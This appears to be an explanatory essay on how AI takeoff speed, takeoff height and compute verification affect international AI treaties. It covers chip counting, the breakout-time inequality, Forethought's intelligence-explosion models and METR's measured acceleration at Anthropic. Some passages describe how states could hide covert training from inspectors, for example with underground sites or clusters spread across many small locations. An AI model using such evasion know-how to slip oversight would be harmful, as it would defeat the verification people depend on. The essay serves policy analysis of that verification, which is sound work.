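# How takeoff speed, takeoff height and the verifiability of compute shape international AI agreements

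## What takeoff speed, takeoff height and compute verification mean

An international agreement on AI development would be a treaty in which states promise to limit, slow or pause work on the most capable AI systems, and let one another check that they keep the promise. No such treaty exists yet. Whether one could work depends on takeoff speed, which is how fast AI capabilities rise once AI does much of AI research, and takeoff height, which is how far they rise before progress levels off. Nobody knows either in advance. The amount of hardware needed to build a dangerous system also matters, because inspectors would find it much harder to detect a few racks in a basement than a hall with a hundred thousand specialised chips.

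### How developers build and run a frontier model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of what current systems can do. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) lists its technical inputs as data, algorithms and computing power, or compute, with skilled people needed to bring them together. Developers first choose a design for a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values called weights. In pre-training, they run enormous amounts of data through the network, much of it from the internet, and adjust the weights to improve its predictions. They then fine-tune the model on narrower material, often with people rating its answers. Each use of the finished model to produce an output is called an inference.

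Engineers count this calculation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, and measure a chip's speed in FLOP per second. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compare FLOP to the distance a car drives and FLOP per second to how fast it goes. By the figures they cite, GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, took about 3×10²³ FLOP to train and about 3×10¹¹ for a single inference, so training used as much compute as about a trillion inferences. A popular service can reach that number, and over a model's life inference can use more compute than training did. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used roughly half of its 2025 compute for research and training and half for serving users. The same chips can do both jobs, so an inspector who only counts chips learns little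 about what they are used for.

Epoch AI estimates that training runs have grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest one it knew of in July 2026 was Grok 4's, at about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. The Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, has a rated speed of 1,979 trillion operations a second at 8-bit precision, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. At that speed, one H100 would need some 8,000 years to do the arithmetic in Grok 4's training, and 100,000 would need about a month. In practice it would take longer, because no cluster sustains the rated speed. Several firms make AI chips of very different power, so analysts convert them all into H100-equivalents by comparing rated speeds. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world's total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents.

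A compute threshold is a number of operations (FLOP) above which a rule applies. In October 2023, a US executive order required companies to notify the government of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Four months later, Sastry and colleagues wrote that no publicly known model had reached that level. President Trump has since revoked the order, and Grok 4 was trained with about five times that much compute. Pistillo and colleagues recommend using a threshold as a filter to select models for closer review, because training compute tracks capability only roughly and better algorithms get more out of each operation. Forecasters account for better algorithms by using effective compute, which is the compute used multiplied by how efficiently the software uses it. If a developer's algorithms become ten times more efficient, its effective compute grows tenfold on the same chips. A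 treaty limit written in plain FLOP therefore allows more capable models each year that algorithms improve, even if every party obeys it.

### Why chips are easier to govern than ideas

A government that wanted to restrain AI could in principle limit any of its inputs. Data and algorithms are poor targets because anyone can copy them at almost no cost, and no one can recall the copies. Sastry and colleagues note that the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. Talent is also a poor target, because researchers have civil liberties and there is no good way to measure how much ability a laboratory holds.

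Chips are physical objects that can be counted, and their specifications show how much work they can do. Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and only one user can occupy it at a time. Chips have also been scarce. In early 2024, even companies with budgets in the billions waited months or years for large orders. A few firms dominate both production and ownership. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, TSMC manufactures about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

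AI computing also uses a lot of electricity. OpenAI disclosed that its compute drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later, which Epoch AI equates to the consumption of about 1.5 million American homes. *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that all the AI chips in Epoch AI's global count need more than 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses. Data centres that draw this much power need substations, cooling plant and permits, which outsiders can study. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia had 7% of the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to count chips in another country, but Huawei's site was a known one, and finding a site that its owner has tried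 to hide is harder.

Sastry and colleagues concede this. A state could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant, and even when a data centre is in plain view, observers cannot see which models it runs. Developers may also stop needing large sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that inspections for hidden clusters get harder as developers learn to spread training over many small ones, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that progress in algorithms could also make verification much harder. The case for governing AI through chips is strong as long as dangerous training needs many of them.

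### Takeoff speed

"Takeoff speed" is an established term with several competing definitions. The loosest ones only sort takeoffs into soft and hard, or slow and fast. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured the time from human-level AI to superintelligence, which is AI that far surpasses people at nearly everything. He called a takeoff slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if it took months or years, and fast if it took minutes to days.

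Other definitions of takeoff speed can be checked against data. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed in 2018 that takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* applied the same test to the historical record. The only growth spurts abrupt enough to count as faster than slow came before 3000 BC, and the earliest was probably caused by the start of farming. Statisticians already measure output, but it can lag behind AI capabilities. Tom Davidson, whose report for Open Philanthropy is among the most detailed on the subject, notes that capabilities might grow explosively while bottlenecks elsewhere hold GDP back. A government that waited for growth figures before responding could therefore act too late.

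Davidson prefers to define takeoff by the share of cognitive tasks that AI could readily automate, weighted by their economic value in 2020. His takeoff begins at 20% and ends at 100%. He admits that the starting point is fairly arbitrary and that the percentages would be hard to measure. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) instead measures the time between named milestones. The first is the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a leading AI project's whole coding staff. The last is artificial superintelligence, defined as an AI that is twice as far above the best humans as they are above the median professional at virtually all cognitive tasks.

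These measures start and stop at different moments, so two forecasters can agree about what will happen and still disagree about whether it is "fast". The milestones are the most useful for treaty design, because a treaty has to forbid something specific and negotiators will want to know how long it takes to get there. Speed can also be expressed as a ratio, the number of years of progress at the recent pace that developers make in one calendar year. At a ratio of ten, a lead that took two years to build at the old pace amounts to about ten weeks of progress. Ratios of that size appear mostly in discussions of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI software, the better software speeds up the next improvement, and progress accelerates without any growth in the number of chips. Estimates of how likely that is depend on growth models.

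Most of the early debate was about which takeoff speed to expect. In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord asked which speed would be better. They favored a slow takeoff for three reasons. First, safety researchers do not yet know what form advanced AI will take, and a slow takeoff would give them time to see the problem and work on it directly. Second, the wider public would also see the problem and might put in hundreds of times the effort made up to that point. Third, competitors would have time to catch up with the first developer, which would preserve more of the existing balance of power and leave the world less exposed to a single system going wrong.

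They therefore advised anyone with influence to push for a slow takeoff, but advised technical researchers to work mainly on the fast case, where few others will have time to contribute and each extra piece of work matters more. They thought the field had absorbed the second point and neglected the first. The "hundreds of times" figure is a guess made by comparison with climate change, but the argument for a treaty depends on the first point, which implies that takeoff speed is partly a choice.

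Their third reason is less clearly an advantage for negotiators. Competitors that have had time to catch up must also sign a treaty, and each is closer to the lead if it cheats. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind it. If the leader halts, the follower draws level after 12 months. With the same six-month lag but as much compute as the leader, the follower needs only 4.4 months. This doesn't make a fast takeoff preferable, but rough parity between rivals both helps and hinders an agreement between them.

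### Takeoff height

Takeoff height has no settled name. Much of the literature calls it the distance to effective limits, and some authors discuss it without naming it. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* separates how fast progress is from whether a feedback loop carries capabilities to an extremely high level before they flatten out near some fundamental limit. The AI Futures Project ends its model where capabilities approach "the limits of intelligence". In some of its simulations, the rise in capabilities stalls well before superintelligence and resumes only when more compute arrives.

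One can measure height by the last milestone AI reaches before progress levels off, by the orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of effective compute between the start of the takeoff and its ceiling, or by the number of years it would take to reach the ceiling at the recent rate of progress. The advantage of using years is that dividing height by speed gives the length of the takeoff. If the ceiling is five years of recent progress away and developers make ten years' worth of progress per calendar year, the takeoff lasts six months. If the ceiling is fifty years away, the takeoff lasts five years at the same speed. A takeoff can be fast and short or slow and very tall, so a forecast of its speed is not enough to predict its height, or vice versa.

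### What a treaty has to do, and how quickly

A treaty of this kind has to set a rule, such as a cap on the size of training runs or a pause in them. Its parties must also be able to detect violations and respond to them. Verification is how they detect violations, by checking whether other parties are keeping the agreement. The UN Scientific Advisory Board also expects verification to deter violations and to let honest parties show that they are complying.

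In practice verification would start from declared compute, the chips and data centres that each state or company has reported to the others. The hard case is a covert project: secret development on compute that nobody declared. Finding one is of little use if the finding comes too late. A US assessment of how to verify the START nuclear treaty, which Gan cites, distinguished gathering information from judging how much the cheating matters, and both of these from having countermeasures ready in time. For AI the requirement comes down to one line:

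*detection time + response time < breakout time*

Detection time runs from the start of a breach to its discovery. Response time runs from discovery until an action takes effect. The term also covers the time states need to act on a warning signal, whether or not anybody has cheated. A warning signal is an event or finding that shows states an AI danger before it is too late. Breakout time is how long the cheater needs to reach the capability that the agreement was meant to prevent.

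Gan writes the condition as an inequality for a mutual pause, where breakout time is the time the follower needs to reach the leader's frozen frontier. In Gan's example, breakout time starts at 12 months. This is longer than the follower's six-month lag because the follower makes most of its early progress by picking up what the leader has already worked out, and there is less to pick up as the gap closes. Breakout time shrinks during the pause because both countries keep installing chips, so a country that starts cheating later has more hardware. It falls to 8.6 months after one year of compliance and 5.7 months after two. Suppose that inspectors need four months to find a covert project and governments need three to act. The total of seven months is fast enough at the start and after one year, but too slow after two. The lag, the catch-up time and the growth of compute are illustrative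 assumptions, but breakout time shrinks as hardware accumulates, whatever the exact figures.

Takeoff speed affects the right-hand side of the condition. The faster capabilities rise once AI does the research, the shorter the breakout time, while inspectors and cabinets work at much the same pace as before. The compute needed for dangerous training affects the left-hand side, because a project that needs a hundred thousand chips and a power station's worth of electricity is detected sooner than one that fits in a warehouse. Takeoff height determines what a state wins by breaking out and what the others lose if they respond late, but it doesn't directly change either side. If the ceiling is low, a successful cheat gains a modest lead that rivals can live with until they catch up. A high ceiling could make the lead decisive, which increases both the temptation to cheat and the damage from missing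 a single site.

This became a practical political issue in 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the AI Futures Project each published proposals to pace frontier development. Both met the objection that a government that restrains its own companies may hand the lead to a foreign rival. The AI Futures Project's answer, called Plan A, is an agreement between the United States and China. The two countries would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They would pause development in 2035 at the level of top human experts and resume it in 2040, so the inequality would have to hold for five years.

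## Estimating how fast capabilities will rise

The breakout time a treaty leaves depends on takeoff speed, which nobody has yet observed. Analysts estimate takeoff speed by modelling how AI progress would accelerate further progress once AI did the research. Since late 2026, they have also been able to check parts of these models against data from inside a leading company.

Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy modelled chip spending, better chips, better algorithms and the gradual automation of research together. He gave about even odds that AI would go from automating 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them in under three years. Later work addresses the narrower question of how fast AI could improve if the stock of chips stayed the same, which matters more for a treaty based on counting chips.

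### The loop and its equation

Davidson and Daniel Eth described the loop in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They use "software" to mean everything that improves AI apart from hardware: network designs, training methods, data, and the tools around a finished model. Better software makes each AI researcher more capable and lets a developer run more of them on the same chips. The added research labour then improves the software further. Diminishing returns slow the loop, because researchers find the easiest improvements first.

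A second Forethought paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), puts the loop into three equations borrowed from the economics of growth:

*rate of change of S = a × R^λ × S^(1 − β)*

*R = (b × L)^α × (c × C)^(1 − α)*

*L = d × S*

| Symbol | Meaning | Central value |
|---|---|---|
| S | Level of AI software | Starts at 1 |
| R | Research input, a blend of labour and compute | |
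| L | Research labour, which AI supplies in proportion to S | |
| C | Compute for experiments | Constant |
| α | Weight of labour, as against compute, in research input | 0.5 |
| λ | How much extra effort helps when many researchers work in parallel (below 1 because they duplicate one another's work) | 0.6 |
| β | How quickly improvements get harder to find as software improves | 0.25 |

The constants a, b, c and d only make the model start at the right growth rate.

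Suppose software doubles. Research labour doubles with it, since AI does the research. Labour has only half the weight and some of the effort is duplicated, so the extra labour raises the pace by a factor of 2^0.3, or 23%. But the next improvements are harder to find, which cuts the pace by 16%. On balance the next doubling goes about 3.5% faster than the last. In general:

*next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(β − λα)*

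The returns parameter, r, is λα divided by β. When r is above 1, the exponent is negative and each doubling takes less time than the one before. When r is exactly 1, software grows at a steady exponential rate. When r is below 1, each doubling takes longer, so progress slows even though AI does all the research. The central values in the table give an r of 1.2.

Analysts can estimate r from history, because r is the number of times software doubles when the total research labour spent on it doubles. The best data, Epoch AI's on computer vision, give about 1.4. Forethought doubled that figure because more efficient training also produces more capable AI, then raised it to 4 to include improvements made after pre-training. It cut the figure to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing, and to 1.7 because researchers would no longer get bigger machines for discovering new methods.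 It then cut it to 1.2 because many of the easy gains will already have been made by 2030.

Most of these steps are judgements, and the answer is sensitive to them. The first adjustment, a doubling, is a compromise between small machine-learning experiments, which suggest a factor of 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5. With a factor of 1.7, r would be 1.02, almost exactly at the threshold between acceleration and slowdown. Forethought's full range for r is 0.4 to 3.6, with about a 40% chance that progress slows after its initial jump.

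### Forethought's simulation

The simulation begins when a company deploys AI that can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally able AI copies, thinking 30 times as fast. This raises research labour 900-fold. Software progress speeds up much less, because the copies duplicate work and share the same chips. By the equations above, 30 times as many researchers multiply the pace by 2.8 and 30 times the thinking speed multiplies it by 5.5, for a total of about 15. Five AI researchers surveyed gave answers equivalent to a tenfold speed-up when asked about the overall effect, and 28-fold when asked about each source of speed-up separately. Forethought used a lower estimate, with a median of 8-fold and a range of 2 to 32, partly because weaker AI systems would already have made some of the easy gains.

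It then ran the model many times with inputs drawn at random from these ranges. The runs held compute constant and assumed that software could improve by the equivalent of 6 to 16 years of recent progress before reaching its limits. More than three years of AI progress happened within one year in about 60% of the runs, and more than ten years of progress did in about 20%. In about 40%, three years of progress happened within four months.

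"Progress" here means total progress from software and compute. Forethought assumes that each contributed half of recent progress. With compute fixed, all progress must come from software, so three years of total progress require six years of software progress at the recent rate. If software steadily improves at eight times that rate, this takes nine months, and total progress is only four times its recent rate.

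The headline result depends more on the assumed initial jump than on the feedback loop. At a steady pace, three years of total progress fit into one year if software moves six times as fast as before. Under Forethought's range, there is about a 60% chance that the initial speed-up is at least that large, so the headline result would hardly change if r were exactly 1 in every run. Acceleration matters much more over short periods. Three years of progress fit into four months in 41% of the simulation's runs, but this would happen in only 21% if the initial pace never changed, because it would then require an 18-fold speed-up from the start. These short bursts are the dangerous ones for a treaty because they would end within the seven months that detection and response take in Gan's example.

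Forethought calls the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and doesn't trust its exact numbers. The model is conservative in assuming constant compute, since companies would probably keep adding chips, but it also assumes that nobody pauses to check that a new system is safe or legal. In a variant where AI speeds up research gradually over five years, the chance of ten years of progress in one year rises from under 20% to 32%. However, that variant also uses more favourable values for r and for the limits of software.

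### How long each round takes

If r stayed above 1 forever, the equations would predict infinitely good software by a finite date. Forethought assumes that software has recently doubled every three months. If r is 2.5 and progress starts eight times faster than that, the first doubling takes about 11 days. Each later doubling takes 12% less time than the one before, so infinitely many fit into a little over three months. Forethought avoids this by making r fall as software nears its limits. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord describes another effect that could slow progress much earlier.

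AI improves in rounds. In each round, a person or an AI has to think of a change, build it into a new system and test the result before the new system can start on the next change. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. If every round takes at least a week, at most 52 fit into a year, and 52 finite improvements can't add up to an infinite one. Ord proves more generally that growth reaches infinity by a finite date only if generation times shrink towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many rounds to fit in before that date.

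He thinks this very unlikely. An AI might redesign the tools around itself in seconds, but better pre-training takes months, and a successor to the machines that print advanced chips could take decades. The quick rounds of improvement affect only a small part of what makes AI good at research, so their gains would soon run out. He finds it plausible that progress would accelerate while AI shortens the rounds, settle into a faster but steady exponential once they can't get any shorter, and eventually flatten out.

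Forethought had considered a milder form of the problem. In one variant of its simulation, developers use part of each software gain to shorten training runs, and the chance of compressing three years of AI progress into one barely changes. But that variant lets training runs shrink without limit, so it doesn't answer Ord's objection.

Ord argues convincingly against infinite growth, but his argument does much less to rule out a dangerous takeoff. He notes that a constant tenfold speed-up would deliver a decade of progress every year without changing the shape of the curve. He also warns that early measurements may not reveal where a takeoff is going. For example, monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% is faster than exponential, but would never reach infinity if the pattern continued. He suggests requiring frontier companies to report their generation times, which would give outsiders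 an early sign of how short those times are getting.

### Scarce compute for experiments

A more practical objection is that researchers need chips to test their ideas. If the number of AI researchers rises 900-fold and the number of chips doesn't, most of them will spend their time waiting for chips. Forethought's equations assume that labour can make up for scarce compute at a constant rate, however scarce compute gets (an elasticity of substitution of 1). If research instead depends on whichever input is scarcest, extra labour soon adds almost nothing. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, whom Forethought cites as sceptics, doubt that a software explosion would last beyond a tenfold improvement in algorithms.

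There are several replies to the claim that limited compute for experiments will hold back progress. Better algorithms have reduced the compute that experiments need, so the same chips can run more of them. Abundant labour could also design smaller experiments, choose them better and catch mistakes before they waste a run. People who work on AI told the AI Futures Project's researchers in interviews that they thought a tenfold cut in their compute would slow them down by only 40%. And progress has continued even though companies can't run many more experiments at the scale of their largest models than they used to, because those models have grown along with the supply of compute.

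None of these replies is conclusive. The interviewees were imagining a shortage they had not experienced, and what works in experiments that use little compute may not work in a very large model. Until 2026 there was little direct evidence on either side.

### Measured acceleration at Anthropic

In 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing staff at Anthropic. METR tracked an internal index that combines scores on many tests, most of them with checkable answers. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, the index rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards. METR estimated that the rise had sped up by a factor of 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about how hard the test questions were, the estimate ranged from 1.1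 to 2.9.

AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. That is a fair summary, but "twice as fast" refers to points on an index. Ord notes that the same progress can look exponential on one reasonable scale and linear on another, so a different index could show a different acceleration.

METR concluded that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of it by October 2026. Outsiders can't check the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help rival developers. Some of the removed evidence was also ambiguous.

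If AI doubles the pace of overall progress, it must be multiplying research labour by much more than two. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its study, works backwards from the study's finding in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). She reasons that algorithms are only one source of progress, so they must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Better algorithms in turn depend on both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or four to nine times. Sustaining the pace as ideas get harder to find takes even more labour, and Cotra's rough guess for late 2026 is tenfold.

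Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about twelvefold. The agreement is encouraging, but staff estimates are weak evidence. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic survey, METR (2026) criticised the small sample and the framing of the questions, and cited its own research on how badly people judge such effects. Cotra's calculation also assumes the same trade-off between labour and compute as Forethought's equations, so it isn't evidence that the trade-off is right.

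The finding does bear on the compute objection. If research moved only as fast as its scarcest input, more labour without faster growth in compute should have changed little. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concludes that a doubling of progress rules out the strong form of the objection. He still thinks a shortage of compute could hold back progress later, and that some algorithms may be discoverable only on larger machines, so a fixed stock of chips could slow discovery. METR reported no sign of a bottleneck, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic also removed the analysis behind that claim.

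Mowshowitz also points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's released models could see a single jump in capabilities and an otherwise unchanged trend. The acceleration is clear only when one includes models that the company uses internally but hasn't released. This matters for verification because a foreign government that relied on public products to estimate takeoff speed could miss the start of a takeoff.

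People can disagree even with full access. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration, met when AI plausibly doubles the pace of progress. Anthropic said in a securities filing that it might soon meet this threshold, but Cotra thinks it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

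### Time horizons and shares of research

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete half the time. Task length is measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Ord describes the time horizon's growth in recent years as exponential, or perhaps faster. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026) conclude from METR's tests of public models that the abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly but also getting harder to measure.

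Longer time horizons show that AI can take on longer tasks, but they don't translate easily into research speed. The AI Futures Project used to forecast full automation of coding from time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they looked for alternatives because nobody knows how long a horizon AI would need to replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Forecasters also disagree about whether the trend should bend upwards as effective compute grows, and different answers give vastly different dates. Ord adds that a model could reach an infinite time horizon on tasks of this kind and still lack abilities that the tasks don't test, such as creativity or learning from few examples.

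Another approach is to measure how much of a company's research AI already does. Anthropic has published a graph of the share of its research and development tasks at each level of automation over time. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extended the trend and projected that Claude, Anthropic's model, would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

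The share of research tasks that AI does doesn't measure how much it speeds up research. If AI took over a quarter of the work and did nothing for the rest, the same people could move about a third faster. The gain could be much larger if AI also helped with the work that people still led, or smaller if a difficult step that AI can't do held up everything after it. The share is a better measure of how much of the research still needs people.

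Code output can mislead in the opposite direction, because programmers write more code when it takes less effort. Thomas Kwa of METR argued from Anthropic's figures that faster coding alone can't explain a large enough rise in output. If researchers spend half their time on other work and can't shorten that half, even instant code could at most double their output, so a much larger rise suggests that the other work has sped up too. The argument fails if much of the extra code is of little use. One commenter suggested that programmers now test more product ideas but find good ones about as often as before.

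### Forecasts for 2027

METR's finding led the AI Futures Project to revise its forecasts within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI alone has sped up progress to 1.7 times its earlier pace. They focus on the Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human team without AI. All of them expect it to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. In August, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest of the group, gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

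| Method | Date of Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's research taste (its skill at choosing what to try) in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the shares of Anthropic's tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing research benefit of each extra point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
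| Keep only the runs of the AI Futures Model that match a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them draw on data from Anthropic. The last method also depends on the few remaining runs of the AI Futures Model, which had just underestimated the acceleration. Even with its most aggressive settings, the model had given less than a 4% chance of so much acceleration by November.

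The group's forecasting record is mixed. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, their 2025 scenario of a rapid takeoff. They later revised that figure to about 75%. In the spring, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November, the group judged that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. A treaty shouldn't depend on the date in any one of these forecasts.

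These forecasts also mostly concern when a takeoff begins, and a fast approach to full automation doesn't prove that progress will accelerate after it. The forecast most relevant to speed is for AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks. Lifland and colleagues put the chance that such AI arrives before 2028 at 35% to 65%. In many of their scenarios, it arrives less than a year after full automation.

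Davidson is more cautious about what follows full automation. He divides the loop into stages and asks what METR's evidence implies for each. Better AI has added much more research labour than he expected. That labour has also produced more progress than it could have if compute were a strict limit, though compute shortages may come later. Some recent gains, such as those from reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), came more easily than he had expected, which suggests that research effort yields slightly more progress than he had assumed. He therefore finds an accelerating loop more likely than before, but thinks it "still could go either way".

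He also expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast even if the loop never accelerates. Gan's 12-month breakout time would then fall to four to six months, less than the seven months that inspectors and governments need in the same example.

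## Estimating how far capabilities will rise, and what that does to incentives

A state that could break out of a treaty in a few months will be more tempted to do so if it would gain a very valuable capability. In its simulation, Forethought assumed that software could still improve by 6 to 16 years' worth of recent progress after AI takes over AI research. Forethought based this range on a comparison with the human brain and considers it the least certain input to its model.

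### How much better software could get

A human brain performs about 10²⁴ operations in a lifetime of learning. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that the first AI able to do all AI research will take about 10²⁸ FLOP to train. If that AI, once trained, matches a human expert who uses the same amount of compute, it will have needed 10,000 times as much compute to learn as the expert did. Software could then improve by four orders of magnitude just by matching the brain's learning efficiency. Both figures are uncertain, so Forethought uses a range of two to six orders of magnitude.

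The brain isn't the limit of efficient learning either. Forethought lists seven ways to do better and guesses how much each could add:

| Source of improvement | Guessed gain |
|---|---|
| Far more data than a person takes in during 30 years | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Study of relevant material only | 3 to 10 times |
| Better-prepared material | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints, such as slow signals | 3 to 100 times |
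| The best of the variation between people, combined in one system | 3 to 10 times |
| Better learning algorithms than evolution found | 3 to 30 times |
| Direct communication between AI copies, without language | 3 to 10 times |

Multiplying the low guesses gives about 4 orders of magnitude, and multiplying the high ones gives 14. Forethought considered 14 extremely high and suspected that some of the gains overlap, so it cut the top figure to 10. Adding the 2 to 6 orders of magnitude that separate AI from the brain gives a total of 6 to 16.

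The largest item on the list is based on a rule for language models, which learn most efficiently from about 20 pieces of text per adjustable value. The brain has perhaps 10¹⁴ synapses and takes in only about 10⁹ pieces of data, so by this rule it has far too little data. Forethought acknowledges that the brain may follow a quite different rule. Errors also compound when guesses are multiplied. If all seven guesses were three times too high, correcting them would reduce the total by a factor of more than 1,000. There is also no past example of a gain this large. The largest gain in training efficiency that Forethought cites is a factor of 100 in three years, for GPT-2, an early language model.

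An earlier paper, Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), gives a single figure for software rather than a range. Its summary puts the room for improvement at about 13 orders of magnitude, but the calculation in the body comes to 12, with five to match human learning and seven beyond it. The paper assumes a starting point of 10²⁹ FLOP, ten times the later paper's figure, which leaves AI one order of magnitude further behind the brain. The seven is the midpoint of the later paper's range of 4 to 10. The central estimates are therefore 12 in the earlier paper and 11 in the later one, and they differ only because the papers assume different sizes for one future training run. Both papers use the same method, so the closeness of their estimates is not independent confirmation.

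The method also implies that capabilities would have less room to rise in an early takeoff, because an AI that automated research after a smaller training run would be closer to the brain's efficiency. After a run the size of Grok 4's, about 5×10²⁶ FLOP, it would be 2.7 orders of magnitude less efficient than a person, rather than four or five.

Turning orders of magnitude into years requires a growth rate. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on progress beyond human-level AI, estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. They multiply yearly gains of 1.5 times from better chips, 2.5 times from more spending and 3 times from better algorithms, then round down. At that rate, each order of magnitude takes a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, get more than thirtyfold by including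 improvements made after pre-training. That would shorten 6 to 16 years to about 4 to 11. However, Forethought left such improvements out of the ceiling, so a fair comparison would have to add them there too.

Even the bottom of Forethought's range is well above human level. Drawing on an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, Forethought suggests that a million-fold gain in effective compute could turn 30,000 AI researchers at the level of top experts into 30 million that think four times as fast. The gap in ability between each of them and the top expert would be about three times the gap between the top expert and a median one. This assumes that extra effective compute keeps improving ability as much as it has in recent years.

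### Chips and factories

Better software is only one of the ways AI could improve AI. It could also design better chips, and it could run the robots that build chip factories. Forethought treats each as a separate feedback loop:

| Feedback loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Room for growth (orders of magnitude) | Who would control it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model | 50% | 12 | Owners of existing chips and algorithms, mostly in the US |
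| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and print chips | 65% | 6 | The US with Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | 80% | 5 | Many countries, including China and the Gulf states |

The hardware figures are also rough. Present kinds of chip could supply about two of the six orders of magnitude from chip technology. The rest would require chips that approach a physical minimum for energy per operation. The five orders of magnitude from chip production assume that industry uses only energy captured on Earth.

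A software gain takes effect on machines that a company already owns, so the data centre looks the same from outside. A better chip has to be manufactured, and making more chips requires new factories, which take years to build and need sites, power and specialised machines. No country makes all of those machines itself, so foreign suppliers would see the orders and could refuse them. A treaty could therefore restrain the two hardware loops without inspecting data centres.

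How much this helps depends on how far software improves before it stalls. In one scenario that Forethought finds plausible, software improves by about three orders of magnitude and then slows, and further progress requires more hardware. Treaty partners would then have years to react. In another, software improves by six or more orders of magnitude within months, and the resulting AI also shortens the delays in chipmaking. The decisive stage would be over before anyone noticed new factories. A high limit on software progress favours the United States, which has most of the chips, while a low one strengthens the position of countries that can expand industry quickly, such as China.

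### The view that AI is a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, think that the height of capabilities matters less than these estimates suggest. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI with electricity. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and people and organisations learn to use them. Each stage has its own speed limit, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect the large effects to take decades. Many of the limits lie outside AI, so AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. For example, air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of not replacing it are plain.

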